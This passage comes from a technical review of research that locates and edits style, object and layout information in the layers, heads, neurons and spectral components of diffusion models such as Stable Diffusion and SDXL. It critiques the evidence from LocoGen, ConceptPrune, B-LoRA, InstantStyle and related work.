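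This makes it harder to use a location for editing. Someone editing Stable Diffusion 1.5 can expect the known style layers to work for an untested artist, but with DeepFloyd they would have to repeat the search for each artist.

DeepFloyd also raises the question of whether all prompts in the other models respond at the same layers, because LocoGen chooses a window by its average score over many prompts. If half the prompts responded at layer 6 and the other half at layer 12, the average would hide the split. The paper's individual examples are some evidence against such a split. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the president and the monarch both changed at layer 6, and the Van Gogh and Monet styles both changed at layer 8. In SDXL, all four changed at layer 45. These examples cover only two artists and two offices, so a table of the best window for every prompt would be better evidence than the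 averages.

### What the human raters saw

Basu and colleagues also showed five people 132 pairs of pictures, each pairing an original with one that the model had drawn using the substitute prompt in the controlling layers. The raters judged how far the style, object or fact had changed, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The pairs came from eleven prompts, with three pictures per prompt for each of four models, which did not include DeepFloyd. The list of prompts includes "a town in the style of Monet" twice.

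The researchers report that the raters verified the change in 92.58% of pairs. By their definition, any rating above 1 counts as verification, and the figure corresponds to 611 of the 660 individual ratings. A rating of 2 means that the concept has barely changed. With a stricter cut-off the result looks different:

| Type of concept | Ratings | 2 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
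| Style | 360 | 90% | 38% | 14% |
| Objects | 180 | 92% | 62% | 39% |
| Facts | 120 | 100% | 87% | 59% |

Across all types, 53% of ratings were 4 or 5. The substitution worked well for facts and reasonably well for objects, but raters judged the style completely removed in only one case in seven. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the weakest results, with a rating of 5 in only 13% of cases.

The study shows that substituting a prompt in a few layers usually changes the concept visibly. It didn't test the substitute prompt in other layers, so it can't show that the chosen layers work better than their neighbours. The evidence that these layers matter more than others comes from the CLIP scores.

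### Why causal tracing passed over these layers

In their tracing study, Basu, Zhao and colleagues wrote that cross-attention layers are not causally important. Less than a year later, an overlapping group of researchers changed a picture's style, objects or facts through two to five of these layers. Later papers tend to merge the two findings. For example, *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) credits Basu and colleagues, among others, with showing that cross-attention layers bring in the prompt's semantic content. This fits the substitution results but not the conclusion of the tracing study.

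The findings mostly don't conflict, because tracing tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a concept, while substitution comes closer to testing whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide based mainly on work with language models, illustrates the difference with logic gates.

If an output requires both A and B, breaking A alone is enough to lose it, but when both are broken, repairing A alone does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, repairing one restores the output, and breaking one changes nothing.

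Neither gate fits the results for style in Stable Diffusion. If style needed both layer 8 and layer 9, substituting the prompt in one of them would have been enough, and the search could have stopped at $m = 1$. If either layer were enough, tracing should have found that restoring it brought the style back. A sum with a threshold fits better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 8 and 9 each contribute 3 units of Van Gogh and the other fourteen layers contribute 4 between them, and that the style becomes visible above 5 units. Each operation then gives a different total:

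| Operation | Units of style | Style visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt everywhere | 10 | Yes |
| Substitute prompt in layer 8 | 7 | Yes |
| Substitute prompt in layers 8 and 9 | 4 | No |
| Corrupted prompt, layer 8 restored | 3 | No |
| Corrupted prompt, layers 8 and 9 restored | 6 | Yes |

The first four rows match what the researchers found. The last row is a prediction, which existing methods can test by restoring both layers at once in the corrupted run and checking whether the style returns.

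Tracing was also biased towards residual layers, because their copied outputs contain whatever the clean run has generated so far. Substitution avoids this because the new keys and values depend only on the text, and the model combines them with its current latent.

However, LocoGen compares only cross-attention layers, since no other layer of the U-Net reads the prompt, so it could not have found control anywhere else. The tracing result that residual and self-attention layers can carry a concept may still be true, because information that enters at layers 8 and 9 has to pass through the later layers to reach the image. The two experiments also agree on the cross-attention layer in the middle block. It was the only cross-attention layer that restored anything in the tracing study (an action), and it belongs to the window for objects and facts in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

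### Is this a direct effect?

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues describe causal tracing as a measure of indirect effects and LocoGen as a measure of direct ones. Under Pearl's definitions, LocoGen measures an indirect effect as well. Let $x$ be the Van Gogh prompt, $x^*$ the substitute, $M$ the keys and values in the chosen layers, and $Y$ the score of the picture. LocoGen compares

$$Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x, M(x))$$

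The rest of the network receives the same prompt in both terms, and only the mediator changes. This is the indirect effect, through the chosen layers, of changing the prompt from $x$ to $x^*$. The direct effect would be

$$Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x))$$

A useful experiment would test whether the controlling layers can produce Van Gogh's style by themselves. It would give those layers the prompt that names Van Gogh and give every other layer the substitute.

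Language-model researchers often use "direct" in another sense, for an effect that reaches the output without passing through later components. LocoGen doesn't measure this either. A change at layer 8 passes through every later layer of the U-Net, and then through the latent into all the remaining denoising steps. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, which lets a change affect only one chosen later component and could separate these routes. That would help determine whether layer 8 shapes the brushstrokes itself or passes on information that later layers use to shape them.

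The label matters less for editing. If prompt information about style enters mainly at two layers, changing how those layers process the words may be enough to edit a style, regardless of what happens afterwards. Basu and colleagues make this change with a closed-form edit called LocoEdit, and they also try switching off single neurons in the same layers.

### What neighbouring windows and one score can miss

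Layers far apart in the order of computation may still do similar work, because the down and up blocks use the same grid sizes. In the *P+* experiment, the fine layers that supplied the colour were at both ends of the network, so no short window could have contained them all.

In *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023) gave different prompts to different groups of Stable Diffusion's layers and at different stages of denoising. In one example, they prompted the layers with conflicting animals, colours, postures and styles, and the model produced a red standing cat in an oil-painting style. From such images they concluded that colour and style enter through two separate ranges of layers, 3–5 and 10–13, and objects and layout through layers 6–9. The outermost layers, 1–2 and 14–16, affected none of these.

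Agarwal and colleagues' range for objects includes the window that LocoGen found, layers 6 and 7. Their range for style excludes layers 8 and 9 and has a gap in the middle. A single window covering all the style layers would run from layer 3 to layer 13 and include every object layer, so LocoGen could have returned the style layers only as part of a window too large to be useful for editing.

It isn't clear which group is right. Agarwal and colleagues rely on individual pictures rather than averages. In the example above, the prompts for layers 6–9 contain no style word, so it shows that style can enter through the other layers but not that it must. They do write that naming a style in layers 6–9 had no effect. The two groups also mean different things by style. "Oil painting" is a medium, whereas Van Gogh's name can also bring content such as his skies. Human raters usually thought some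 of the artist's style had survived the substitution, so style may also enter through other layers. Yet when Basu and colleagues extended the window that starts at layer 8 to include layers 10–13, the CLIP score barely fell further. Either those layers add little once layers 8 and 9 have lost the artist's name, or the score can't detect what they add.

Searching small windows of layers could also miss a concept if the model has backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads in language models that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do the task. If a distant cross-attention layer compensated in this way, substituting the prompt in any one small window would leave most of the concept in place. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, searching all pairs of layers would find such cases with little compute. In SDXL, a researcher could start with the best single layer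 and keep adding whichever other layer lowers the score most, whether or not it is adjacent.

The CLIP score creates a more basic problem. For style, LocoGen picks the window whose picture has the lowest score against the full original prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh". A window that removes the style and also spoils the house would therefore be chosen over one that removes only the style. The choice of substitute prompt could make this worse. In the main text, Basu and colleagues describe a substitute that keeps the object and changes only the artist, but an appendix gives it as "a painting", which drops the house too. Their conference poster has "a painting of a house". The published pictures usually keep the house, which suggests that layers 8 and 9 are not essential for it, but the search doesn't select for this.

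*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) searched for the layers that control the words written inside a picture, such as the text on a sign. It patched one cross-attention layer at a time, used software to read the resulting text, and scored how closely that text matched the target. It separately measured how well the rest of the picture still matched the original prompt. A similar test for artistic style could check whether the picture still contains a house, separately from whether it still looks like a Van Gogh.

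## Heads, neurons and subspaces: locations smaller than a layer

According to LocoGen, only two of the sixteen cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, layers 8 and 9, control style, but they process every word of every prompt. Disabling them to remove Van Gogh's style would disable much else. Several teams have therefore looked for smaller parts, inside one layer or spread across many, that matter for one concept and little else.

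They differ on what counts as a part. A cross-attention layer runs several smaller attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has eight heads in each layer, and each uses its own slice of the key and value vectors, which at layer 8 is 160 of the 1,280 numbers. An output matrix $W_O$, which the earlier formulas left out, then combines the heads' results into one update to the image features. A neuron is usually one number in a vector of activations, though the ConceptPrune paper below uses the word for a single weight. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of such vectors. A direction can mix all the numbers, so it need not match any single neuron.

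### Neurons in the controlling layers

After finding the controlling layers, Basu and colleagues tried to remove a style by switching off neurons inside them. Their published list has 57 prompts for six artists, such as "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh". For each artist, they put that artist's name into all 57 prompts and made a second set with no artist's name. The procedure was then:

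1. Take the text vector $c$ at the last subject token of each prompt and multiply it by a key or value matrix, $z = cW$. This gives 1,280 activations.
2. Compute a z-score for each of the 1,280 neurons, which compares its activations with and without the artist's name.
3. Rank the neurons by the absolute value of this score, and set the top 30, 50 or 100 to zero while the model generates.

The pictures became less similar to the phrase "style of" plus the artist's name as the number of neurons rose. Even 100 neurons are only 8% of the 1,280. Image quality also fell with more neurons, and Basu and colleagues suggest that the same neurons carry information about other visual attributes.

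The way attention works makes some damage likely. Attention scores the match between an image position and a word by multiplying the query and key values at each neuron and adding up the products. Setting one key neuron to zero removes its product from the sum for every word in the prompt, so it disappears from the scores for both "Gogh" and "trees".

It is less clear how specific the 100 neurons are to one painter. The prompts used to test the edit were also among those used to select the neurons. Deleting the painter's name also makes some other word the last subject token, so a neuron could rank highly because it responds to painters in general. Basu and colleagues report no comparison with 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also don't switch off Monet's neurons and ask for a Van Gogh, which would show whether the two sets have different effects.

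### Pruning single weights

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, looked outside cross-attention, in the 16 feedforward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Such a layer first expands the features at each image position into a longer vector of hidden neurons $h$, then maps it back with a second matrix $W$. The researchers scored each weight in that second matrix with Wanda, a measure from work on shrinking language models:

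$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert h_j \rVert$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert h_j \rVert$ measures how active that neuron is over all prompts and image positions. A weight scores highly if it is large and its neuron is very active.

They computed the scores for prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and for plain versions such as "a cat". A weight counts as a "skilled neuron" if its Van Gogh score is in the top 2% among the weights feeding the same output and is higher than its score on the plain prompts. They collected these weights over roughly the first ten denoising steps and permanently set them to zero.

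The comparison with the plain prompts is a weak test. Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores, it cancels, and the condition holds whenever hidden neuron $j$ is more active on the Van Gogh prompts, even by 1%.

The edits still removed a great deal. On 50 prompts for each of five artists, the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt fell from 42.1 to 26.9 (on a scale where 100 is a perfect match), the lowest score among five removal methods. On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the number of pictures with nudity fell from 796 to 47. The edits also affected unrelated prompts. Similarity on captions of everyday photographs fell from 31.3 to 29.9, while UCE, a method that rewrites cross-attention weights by formula, left it at 31.3.

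As in LocoGen's search, a low score may also mean that the model no longer draws the subject properly, so a reverse experiment is more informative. When Chavhan and colleagues pruned the weights that scored higher on the plain prompts, the Van Gogh style remained and the object disappeared. They show this only through example pictures, but the LocoGen neuron experiment lacks this kind of contrast.

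They also report that the skilled neurons make up less than 3% of the weights they considered, or about 0.12% of the U-Net, which is still about a million weights. The 2% cut-off largely fixes this share in advance, so it isn't evidence that concepts are compact. The share's small growth over time is more informative. Ten steps with entirely different selections would cover about 20% of the weights considered, so the method must be choosing nearly the same ones at each step.

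Erasing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed a few related breeds. The main object test could not detect this because only one of its ten classes is a dog. In that test, a classifier recognised the erased class in 1.8% of pictures and the remaining classes in 80.4%. An attack that optimises the prompt against the pruned model still produced nudity in 64.8% of attempts, so the model can generate nudity without the pruned weights.

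### Heads that match a category

*Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) scores each of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 categories, such as colour, animals, material and image style, to find out what individual heads do. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, supplied ten words for each category.

The researchers score the heads while the model draws unrelated pictures. At every denoising step and for every head, they pick one random word from each of 34 categories and compute the head's keys for those words. The category whose word best matches the image positions on average gains one count for that head. After 2,100 pictures of 50 steps each, every head has 105,000 counts spread over the categories. Each category then has a list of 128 counts, one per head. The researchers rescale the list to sum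 to 128, so that a value of 1 marks an average head, and call it a head relevance vector.

They count winners instead of adding up attention weights because match scores differ in scale between heads. Before the softmax, the average score in the head with the largest scale is 8.1 times that in the head with the smallest, so the large-scale heads would dominate a plain sum. When they compute the vectors separately for each denoising step, the results group by category rather than by step.

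A count shows which words the image features resemble when a head compares them, but not what the head contributes to the picture. Park and colleagues tested that contribution by multiplying a head's attention to the prompt's content words by −2, one head after another, starting with either the most or the least relevant. In one picture of a copper object, the copper disappeared after they weakened the 11 most relevant heads for material. When they started with the least relevant heads, it stayed visible until they had weakened 71.

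They measured this for six categories as the area between the two curves of CLIP score, where a larger area means a better ordering of heads. Relevance vectors averaged 10.1, and three random orderings averaged −0.6, 1.6 and 1.0. The margin was much smaller for material, where one random ordering reached 5.9 against 6.6 for the relevance vector. Three random orderings are too few to tell how often chance would do that well.

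A factor of −2 makes a head subtract what it would normally add, which is a stronger change than switching it off. Park and colleagues found that weakening works well with factors below zero. The experiment therefore shows that these heads can remove copper from a picture, but a factor of zero would be a clearer test of whether the picture depends on them.

In SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa vanished after the researchers weakened the 211 heads most relevant to furniture. That is 16% of the total, compared with 9% for the copper, though each figure comes from a single example.

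The same vectors can strengthen a concept. Stable Diffusion often draws lavender flowers when asked for "a vase in lavender color". Park and colleagues multiplied each head's attention to "lavender" by twice its relevance to colour minus its relevance to plants. On ten such prompts, chosen because the model often gets them wrong, human raters judged 63.0% of the original pictures and 15.9% of the adjusted ones to be misinterpretations. For "a single rusted nut", the method removed the edible nut but didn't produce the metal one.

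Gains in image editing are harder to attribute to the heads, because Park and colleagues also changed how the underlying editing method treats the edited word. Raters preferred the new method to the next best by a factor of 2.4 for style and 2.5 for weather.

All 34 entries are categories, and the heads that matter for colour presumably handle red as well as lavender. The word in the prompt determines the particular colour. Knowing which heads handle image style is therefore little help to someone who wants to remove Van Gogh's style and keep Monet's.

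### Directions within a head

A relevance vector depends on how a head distributes attention. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied what a head adds to the image features once attention has selected a word. Multiplying a head's value matrix by its part of the output matrix gives a single matrix, $W_{OV}$, which turns a text vector into an update to the image features. Because this matrix is fixed, researchers can analyse it without generating images.

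Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part, or spectral component, responds to one direction $u_i$ among text vectors and writes in one direction $v_i$ among image features, with strength $\sigma_i$. To see which components respond to Van Gogh, Bae and colleagues average the text vectors of "a mountain" over all tokens, do the same for "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and compute the change in each component:

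$$\Delta s_i = \sigma_i\,\big(\bar c_{\text{concept}}\cdot u_i - \bar c_{\text{base}}\cdot u_i\big)$$

As an invented example, suppose adding the style raises the input to a component of strength 2 from 0.1 to 0.6. Its change is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. A component of strength 10 whose input rises from 0.50 to 0.52 changes by only 0.2, so it ranks lower although it amplifies its input five times as much. The method, called spectral nullification, ranks the components of all heads together by the size of this change and subtracts the top few per cent from the matrices.

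In Stable Diffusion 2.1, keeping only the selected components left stylistic patterns without a scene for artists, glowing outlines for neon light, and complete human figures for nudity. The nudity result suggests that the selection included components for "person" as well as "naked". Removing the top 15–20% of components eliminated nudity, but removing more than 30% could degrade pictures in general.

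As further evidence, they projected the difference between the nudity prompts and the base prompts onto the selected components of the two strongest heads. Of CLIP's 49,408 tokens, those closest to the result included "nude", "naked" and "topless". This evidence is partly circular, because the vector they projected was already the difference between those prompts. Projecting the same vector onto an equal number of random components would show how much the selection adds.

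The comparison with other removal methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the top 20% of components set to zero, and five sets of prompts that tend to elicit nudity. The table gives the rounded percentage of prompts that still produced nudity, with Ring-A-Bell averaged over its three versions.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 93 | 25 | 68 | 70 | 51 |
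| ESD (retraining) | 77 | 13 | 25 | 50 | 26 |
| UCE (formula) | 21 | 8 | 41 | 38 | 21 |
| RECE (formula) | 9 | 4 | 25 | 21 | 9 |
| SLD, strong setting (guidance) | 12 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Spectral nullification | 36 | 4 | 18 | 19 | 8 |

Bae and colleagues fairly describe their method as comparable to existing ones. It does better than retraining on all five test sets. Compared with RECE, it does better on three sets, no better on I2P and much worse on Ring-A-Bell. But SLD, which steers generation away from unsafe content without changing any weights, does best on all five at its strong setting. ConceptPrune's 94% reduction on I2P is larger than this method's 83%. However, the two teams found nudity in different shares of the unedited model's pictures (17% and 25%), so they weren't measuring quite the same thing.

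### Smaller units that several concepts share

Choosing smaller units hasn't always meant changing less of the model. Each cross-attention layer has as many spectral components as its width, for a total of 12,480 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The spectral method removes the top 20%, or about 2,500, which is nearly as many as the 2,560 in layers 8 and 9 together. Its advantage over choosing whole layers is that it selects individual components from across the network.

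Heads and components can be only so selective. The model can draw far more concepts than it has heads or components, so concepts have to reuse them in different combinations. When Bae and colleagues compared the top 10% of components for several concepts, most sets overlapped little, but Van Gogh's and Monet's overlapped noticeably more. The lost dog breeds in ConceptPrune fit the same pattern. Sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express activations as a much longer list of features, are meant to get around this limit, but they have to be trained separately.

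An edit to shared units should therefore do the most harm to the concepts most similar to its target, so those are the ones an editor most needs to check. The usual test of side effects uses captions of everyday photographs, which rarely mention Impressionists. A better test would be to remove Van Gogh with each of these methods and then ask for a Monet, but none of the three teams that removed concepts reports having done this.

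## Style and layout in different blocks of the U-Net

Larger parts of the U-Net may separate style from layout more cleanly than heads or neurons do. The red lizard in *P+*, which took its shape from the coarse layers and its colour from the fine ones, was an early sign of this. If the division holds in general, an editor could change the style in one group of layers without changing the composition. Two methods for SDXL rely on this division, and they use the same layers for style but different ones for content.

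### Shape first, colour last

*P+* produced the lizard's shape by giving the subject prompt to only three of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, fewer than the word "coarse" suggests. These are the last layer in the down blocks, the one in the middle block and the first in the up blocks (layers 6 to 8 in the order the data passes through them). The other thirteen layers received the colour prompt.

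The researchers followed this demonstration with two measurements. In one, they combined 50 objects with 20 words for appearance, such as "fuzzy" and "rustic", in 2,000 prompts and generated eight images for each prompt. Layers on the 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids attended proportionally more to the object's name, while layers on the two finer grids attended more to the appearance word. However, a layer can attend to a word and still change little in the picture.

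The researchers also measured the effect on the picture, using 64 random pairs of prompts such as "blue car, impressionism" and "red house, graffiti". They gave the first prompt to every layer, then progressively replaced it with the second, starting in the middle of the U-Net and working outwards. At each stage, they used CLIP to compare the pictures with the object, colour and style words of both prompts. The object changed once the coarse layers had the second prompt, but the colour changed only when all the layers had it. Style was in between, and the researchers concluded that every layer contributes to it.

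The set grew one layer at a time until it covered layers 5 to 10, then jumped to all 16. Because the last step added ten layers at once, it doesn't show which of them colour depends on. It could be all ten or just one or two, and they could be in the downsampling or the upsampling path.

The result also suggests that layers 8 and 9, where LocoGen locates style in version 1.5, are only part of the answer. Both layers are on the 16 × 16 grid, where *P+* places shape, and both had already received the second prompt before the final stage. However, as in the comparison with Agarwal and colleagues, the kinds of style differ, because the *P+* prompts name media and movements rather than individual artists.

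### The block map of SDXL

Sorting layers by grid size is less useful in SDXL, because most layers work on the same grid. SDXL groups its cross-attention layers into eleven stacks. The six inner stacks have ten layers each and the five outer ones have two each, as Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues describe in *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA*. That makes 70 layers, the same total that Basu and colleagues give. The table numbers them in order of execution, starting from one.

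| Stack (name in the code) | Grid | Layers | Role that researchers assign to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `down_blocks.1.attentions.0` and `.1` | 64 × 64 | 1–4 | |
| `down_blocks.2.attentions.0` | 32 × 32 | 5–14 | |
| `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` | 32 × 32 | 15–24 | Layout (InstantStyle) |
| `mid_block.attentions.0` | 32 × 32 | 25–34 | |
| `up_blocks.0.attentions.0` | 32 × 32 | 35–44 | Content (B-LoRA) |
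| `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` | 32 × 32 | 45–54 | Style (InstantStyle and B-LoRA) |
| `up_blocks.0.attentions.2` | 32 × 32 | 55–64 | |
| `up_blocks.1.attentions.0` to `.2` | 64 × 64 | 65–70 | |

The down blocks have 4 + 20 layers, the middle block has 10, and the up blocks have 30 + 6. The stacks for style, layout and content are all on the 32 × 32 grid, the coarsest one. They differ in their position along the network, so the *P+* rule about coarse and fine layers doesn't explain the division.

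### How two teams found the same stack for style

Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024), in *InstantStyle*, wanted to copy the style of a reference image without copying what it shows. They used IP-Adapter, an add-on that gives each cross-attention layer a second set of keys and values, computed from an image:

$$Z = \text{Attn}(Q, K, V) + \lambda_b\,\text{Attn}(Q, K', V')$$

Here $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt, $K'$ and $V'$ come from the reference image, and $\lambda_b$ sets the strength of the image in stack $b$. When $\lambda_b = 0$, the stack does not use the image.

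Wang and colleagues examined the effect of the reference image in each stack and report that `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` captures colour, material and atmosphere, while `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` captures structure and composition. InstantStyle therefore sends the reference image only to the up-block stack, and adds the down-block stack when the user wants to copy the layout too. Wang and colleagues call these the sixth and fourth blocks, but counted consistently from one, they are the seventh and fourth.

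Wang and colleagues offer example pictures without scores as evidence because, they say, style has no agreed definition to measure. They also trained an IP-Adapter from scratch on four million image–text pairs, updating only the style part, and got similar results. So a small part of the network can learn to transfer style on its own. They don't report training any other stack alone, so the experiment can't show that this location is better than the rest.

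B-LoRA is a way of training a model on a single image. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small update to it, the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Frenkel and colleagues tested which parts of SDXL should receive such updates. They treated the six ten-layer stacks as groups 1 to 6, and the two-layer stacks at either end as groups 0 and 7. They trained each group alone and each of the 28 pairs, and compared how well the model reproduced the image. Training groups 4 and 5, the first two stacks of the first up block, worked best. Group 4 held the content and group 5 the style. A user can therefore combine the group 4 update trained on a photograph of a dog with the group 5 update trained on a watercolour.

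Frenkel and colleagues point out that InstantStyle uses the same stack for style. The agreement isn't fully independent, because InstantStyle lists B-LoRA among the works that inspired it. It is still some evidence, since InstantStyle feeds in information from an image, while B-LoRA trains weights.

The quality of the pictures is weaker evidence of where SDXL holds style and content. Frenkel and colleagues measured how closely their results resembled the style and content images, using features from DINO, an image-recognition network. B-LoRA scored 0.881 for style and 0.790 for content. SWAG, an older style-transfer method that does not use SDXL, scored 0.883 and 0.788. So a method can do well on this test without using any division between SDXL's blocks.

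### Where the answers for content differ

InstantStyle's layout stack is group 2 in B-LoRA's numbering, whereas B-LoRA puts content in group 4. Frenkel and colleagues also tested groups 2 and 5 together and found the reproduction satisfactory, but rejected the pair because group 5 then had to learn some of the content as well as the style. The experiment shows only that group 4 leaves less content for group 5 to learn than group 2 does, so group 2 may still hold some.

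Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "content". Layout covers a dog's pose and position, but B-LoRA must also learn the details that distinguish that dog from others. A later stack may be a better place to learn those details, even if the rough shape enters earlier. InstantStyle is meant to keep the reference's content out, so it had no need for a content stack.

*UnZipLoRA* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) splits one image into a subject and a style. The paper found B-LoRA's division too coarse because it failed to recover the subject without its style. UnZipLoRA uses all the stacks in the up blocks and reserves the second up block, layers 65 to 70, for style. The paper also places B-LoRA's style stack in the second up block, although B-LoRA's own numbering puts it in the first.

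In a user study with 34 participants, participants preferred the version with reserved stacks in 86% of responses for style and 55% for the subject. This fits the *P+* finding that fine layers contribute to appearance. It is less clear whether those six layers can carry a style by themselves, because Liu and colleagues write in one place that the reserved stacks serve "only" one purpose and in another that they "predominantly" do. If the style update could still change the first up block, the stack that the other two teams chose may have produced much of the style.

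Newer methods enforce the separation of content and style during training. In *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026), the content and style updates change separate sets of layers, and markers in the prompt determine which layers each update may change. Such a method can work even if the original model mixes style and content, because the training rule keeps the updates apart.

### LocoGen's layers on the same map

In SDXL, Basu and colleagues found that a substitute prompt changed style best in three layers starting at 45, and objects in five layers starting at 15. On the map above, layers 45–47 are the first three of InstantStyle's style stack, and layers 15–19 are the first five of its layout stack. Neither team compares its result with the other's, so the match is an inference from the layer counts, and it depends on how Basu and colleagues numbered SDXL's layers. Their published lists for Stable Diffusion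 1.5, 2.1, OpenJourney and DeepFloyd run from the down blocks through the middle block to the up blocks, which suggests the same order for SDXL. Other conventions would change the result:

| Numbering | Layer 45 (style) | Layer 15 (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of execution, from one | Style stack | Layout stack |
| Order of execution, from zero | Style stack | Layout stack |
| Middle block last | `up_blocks.0.attentions.2` | Layout stack |
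| Key and value matrices separately, from zero | Layout stack | `down_blocks.2.attentions.0` |

The last convention is unlikely, since the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 make sense only if the numbers refer to layers. The third is plausible, because software doesn't always list layers in the order they run.

If the order of execution is right, the match is unlikely to be luck. A window of three layers placed at random would fall entirely inside the style stack 8 times in 68, and a window of five would fall entirely inside the layout stack 6 times in 66. Both would happen together about once in a hundred tries. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the match, because "objects" and "layout" differ, and replacing Snoopy with a dog changes the character's identity more than its position.

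LocoGen and B-LoRA also place content in different layers. LocoGen's search included windows inside B-LoRA's content stack, layers 35 to 44, but chose layers 15 to 19. The prompt's words for an object may have the most influence in the down blocks, even though a new object is easiest to learn in the up blocks.

In SDXL, the layers that control facts such as who is US president also start at layer 45, so the style stack must handle more than style. Similarly, B-LoRA's style update often includes the object's colour, so restyling an object known by its colour can make it unrecognisable. The stack seems to control appearance broadly, and an edit there to remove Van Gogh's style would change weights that also affect what the president looks like.

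### Self-attention and layout

The cross-attention experiments show where layout information enters the image, but cross-attention alone can't keep a layout consistent, because each image position attends to the prompt separately. In self-attention, a position on a roof gives most weight to positions with similar features, often other parts of the roof. These weights describe which parts of the picture belong together, while the values the layer averages encode their appearance.

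This makes it possible to copy appearance and arrangement separately. Wang and colleagues describe two methods, StyleAligned and Swapping Self-Attention, that take self-attention keys and values from the run that generates the reference image. The queries still come from the new image, so each position in it receives matching texture from the reference. They report that the work on Swapping Self-Attention showed that this transfers style in the up blocks, but lets content leak in from the reference in the down and middle blocks. That agrees with the cross-attention results for SDXL, where style is tied to an up block and layout to a down block.

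Other methods control attention to preserve an image's structure during an edit. Wang and colleagues include in this group Plug-and-Play, which edits existing images using text prompts.

In causal tracing, restoring the whole output of the first self-attention layer brought back style, but that doesn't show whether the attention weights or the values carried it. An experimenter could test this by restoring each separately. If self-attention weights hold the layout, restoring only the weights should recover the composition without the brushwork.

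When the reference is a photograph, methods that swap keys and values must first work backwards to a noise pattern that would generate the photograph, a process called inversion. Wang and colleagues show that inversion can lose fine texture and material, which are part of the style the user wants to copy.

### Styles that carry composition

A reference image tests the separation harder than a prompt does, because it always contains its own subject. When that subject appears in the new picture, researchers call it content leakage. Wang and colleagues found that the ordinary IP-Adapter copied objects from the reference at a strong setting and lost the style at a weak one. Even after they tuned the strength by hand, flowers from one reference appeared on a dog's tail, and a woman from another appeared in a picture that should not have included her. When they sent the image only to the style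 stack, the leakage disappeared, even at full strength.

They also tried to remove the content before it reached the U-Net. Because CLIP puts images and texts in the same space, they could subtract the vector for a description such as "balloons, white cat" from the vector for the reference image:

$$e_{\text{style}} = e_{\text{image}} - s\,e_{\text{content}}$$

A larger $s$ removed more of the balloons and the cat, but the user has to name everything unwanted and still tune the strength by hand.

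The separation is weakest for styles that consist partly of composition. Wang and colleagues' references include a round paper-cut and an image of an animal in a human stance. Sending these images to the style stack alone loses the roundness and the stance, which many people would regard as part of the style. Sending them to the layout stack as well restores both, but in another example that setting also let in some of the reference's content. The layout stack doesn't separate the shapes a user considers stylistic from other shapes, which is also a problem for Van Gogh's swirling sky.

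If the style reference has a busy background, B-LoRA's style update may include objects from it, so Frenkel and colleagues recommend cropping the image to its centre. They also found that naming the reference's subject in the style part of the prompt changed the structure of the new picture. In scenes with many elements, B-LoRA may fail to reproduce the arrangement.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, B-LoRA treated the colour of a balloon as part of its style. Participants preferred UnZipLoRA's separation of subject and style in 63% of responses. But when a highly abstract style distorted a bear's shape, neither method could recover a natural-looking bear, because a single training image doesn't show whether the unusual shape comes from the bear or the drawing style.

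### Different strengths in different regions

Most of these methods apply one strength to the whole picture. *Local Content-Style Control for Diffusion-based Image Stylization* (Semmo, 2026) replaces IP-Adapter's single number per stack, $\lambda_b$, with a map of values, one for each image position. An illustrator could then weaken the style on a face and keep it at full strength in the background. A second map controls how closely each region follows the original photograph. It works through ControlNet, an add-on network that keeps a generated image close to a given structure.

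Semmo tested the maps in a fast four-step version of SDXL, on 300 combinations of photograph, style and starting noise. Changes to one region spread only partly to the rest. More than a quarter of the image's width away from the region, the picture changed about 26–33% as much as it did inside, and 13–24% as much as it did with new starting noise.

The content control affected texture as well as edges. Reducing the style strength from 1.0 to 0.4 moved the texture measure 0.063 towards the photograph and barely altered the edges (0.006). Raising the content strength from 0.5 to 0.8 moved the edges by 0.026 and the texture by 0.046, nearly twice the texture effect of reducing the style strength from 1.0 to 0.7 (0.024). The content control uses the photograph as its guide, so it also brings back some of the photograph's texture. Semmo suggests raising the style strength in the same region to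 compensate.

The style control also can't follow fine outlines, because SDXL's cross-attention layers work on grids of at most 64 × 64 positions. Semmo applied the style image in all eleven stacks, as the hardest test of whether changes would stay inside a region. Repeating the test with the image applied only in the style stack, `up_blocks.0.attentions.1`, would show whether that stack changes texture with even less effect on edges.

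## When in the denoising process a concept is fixed

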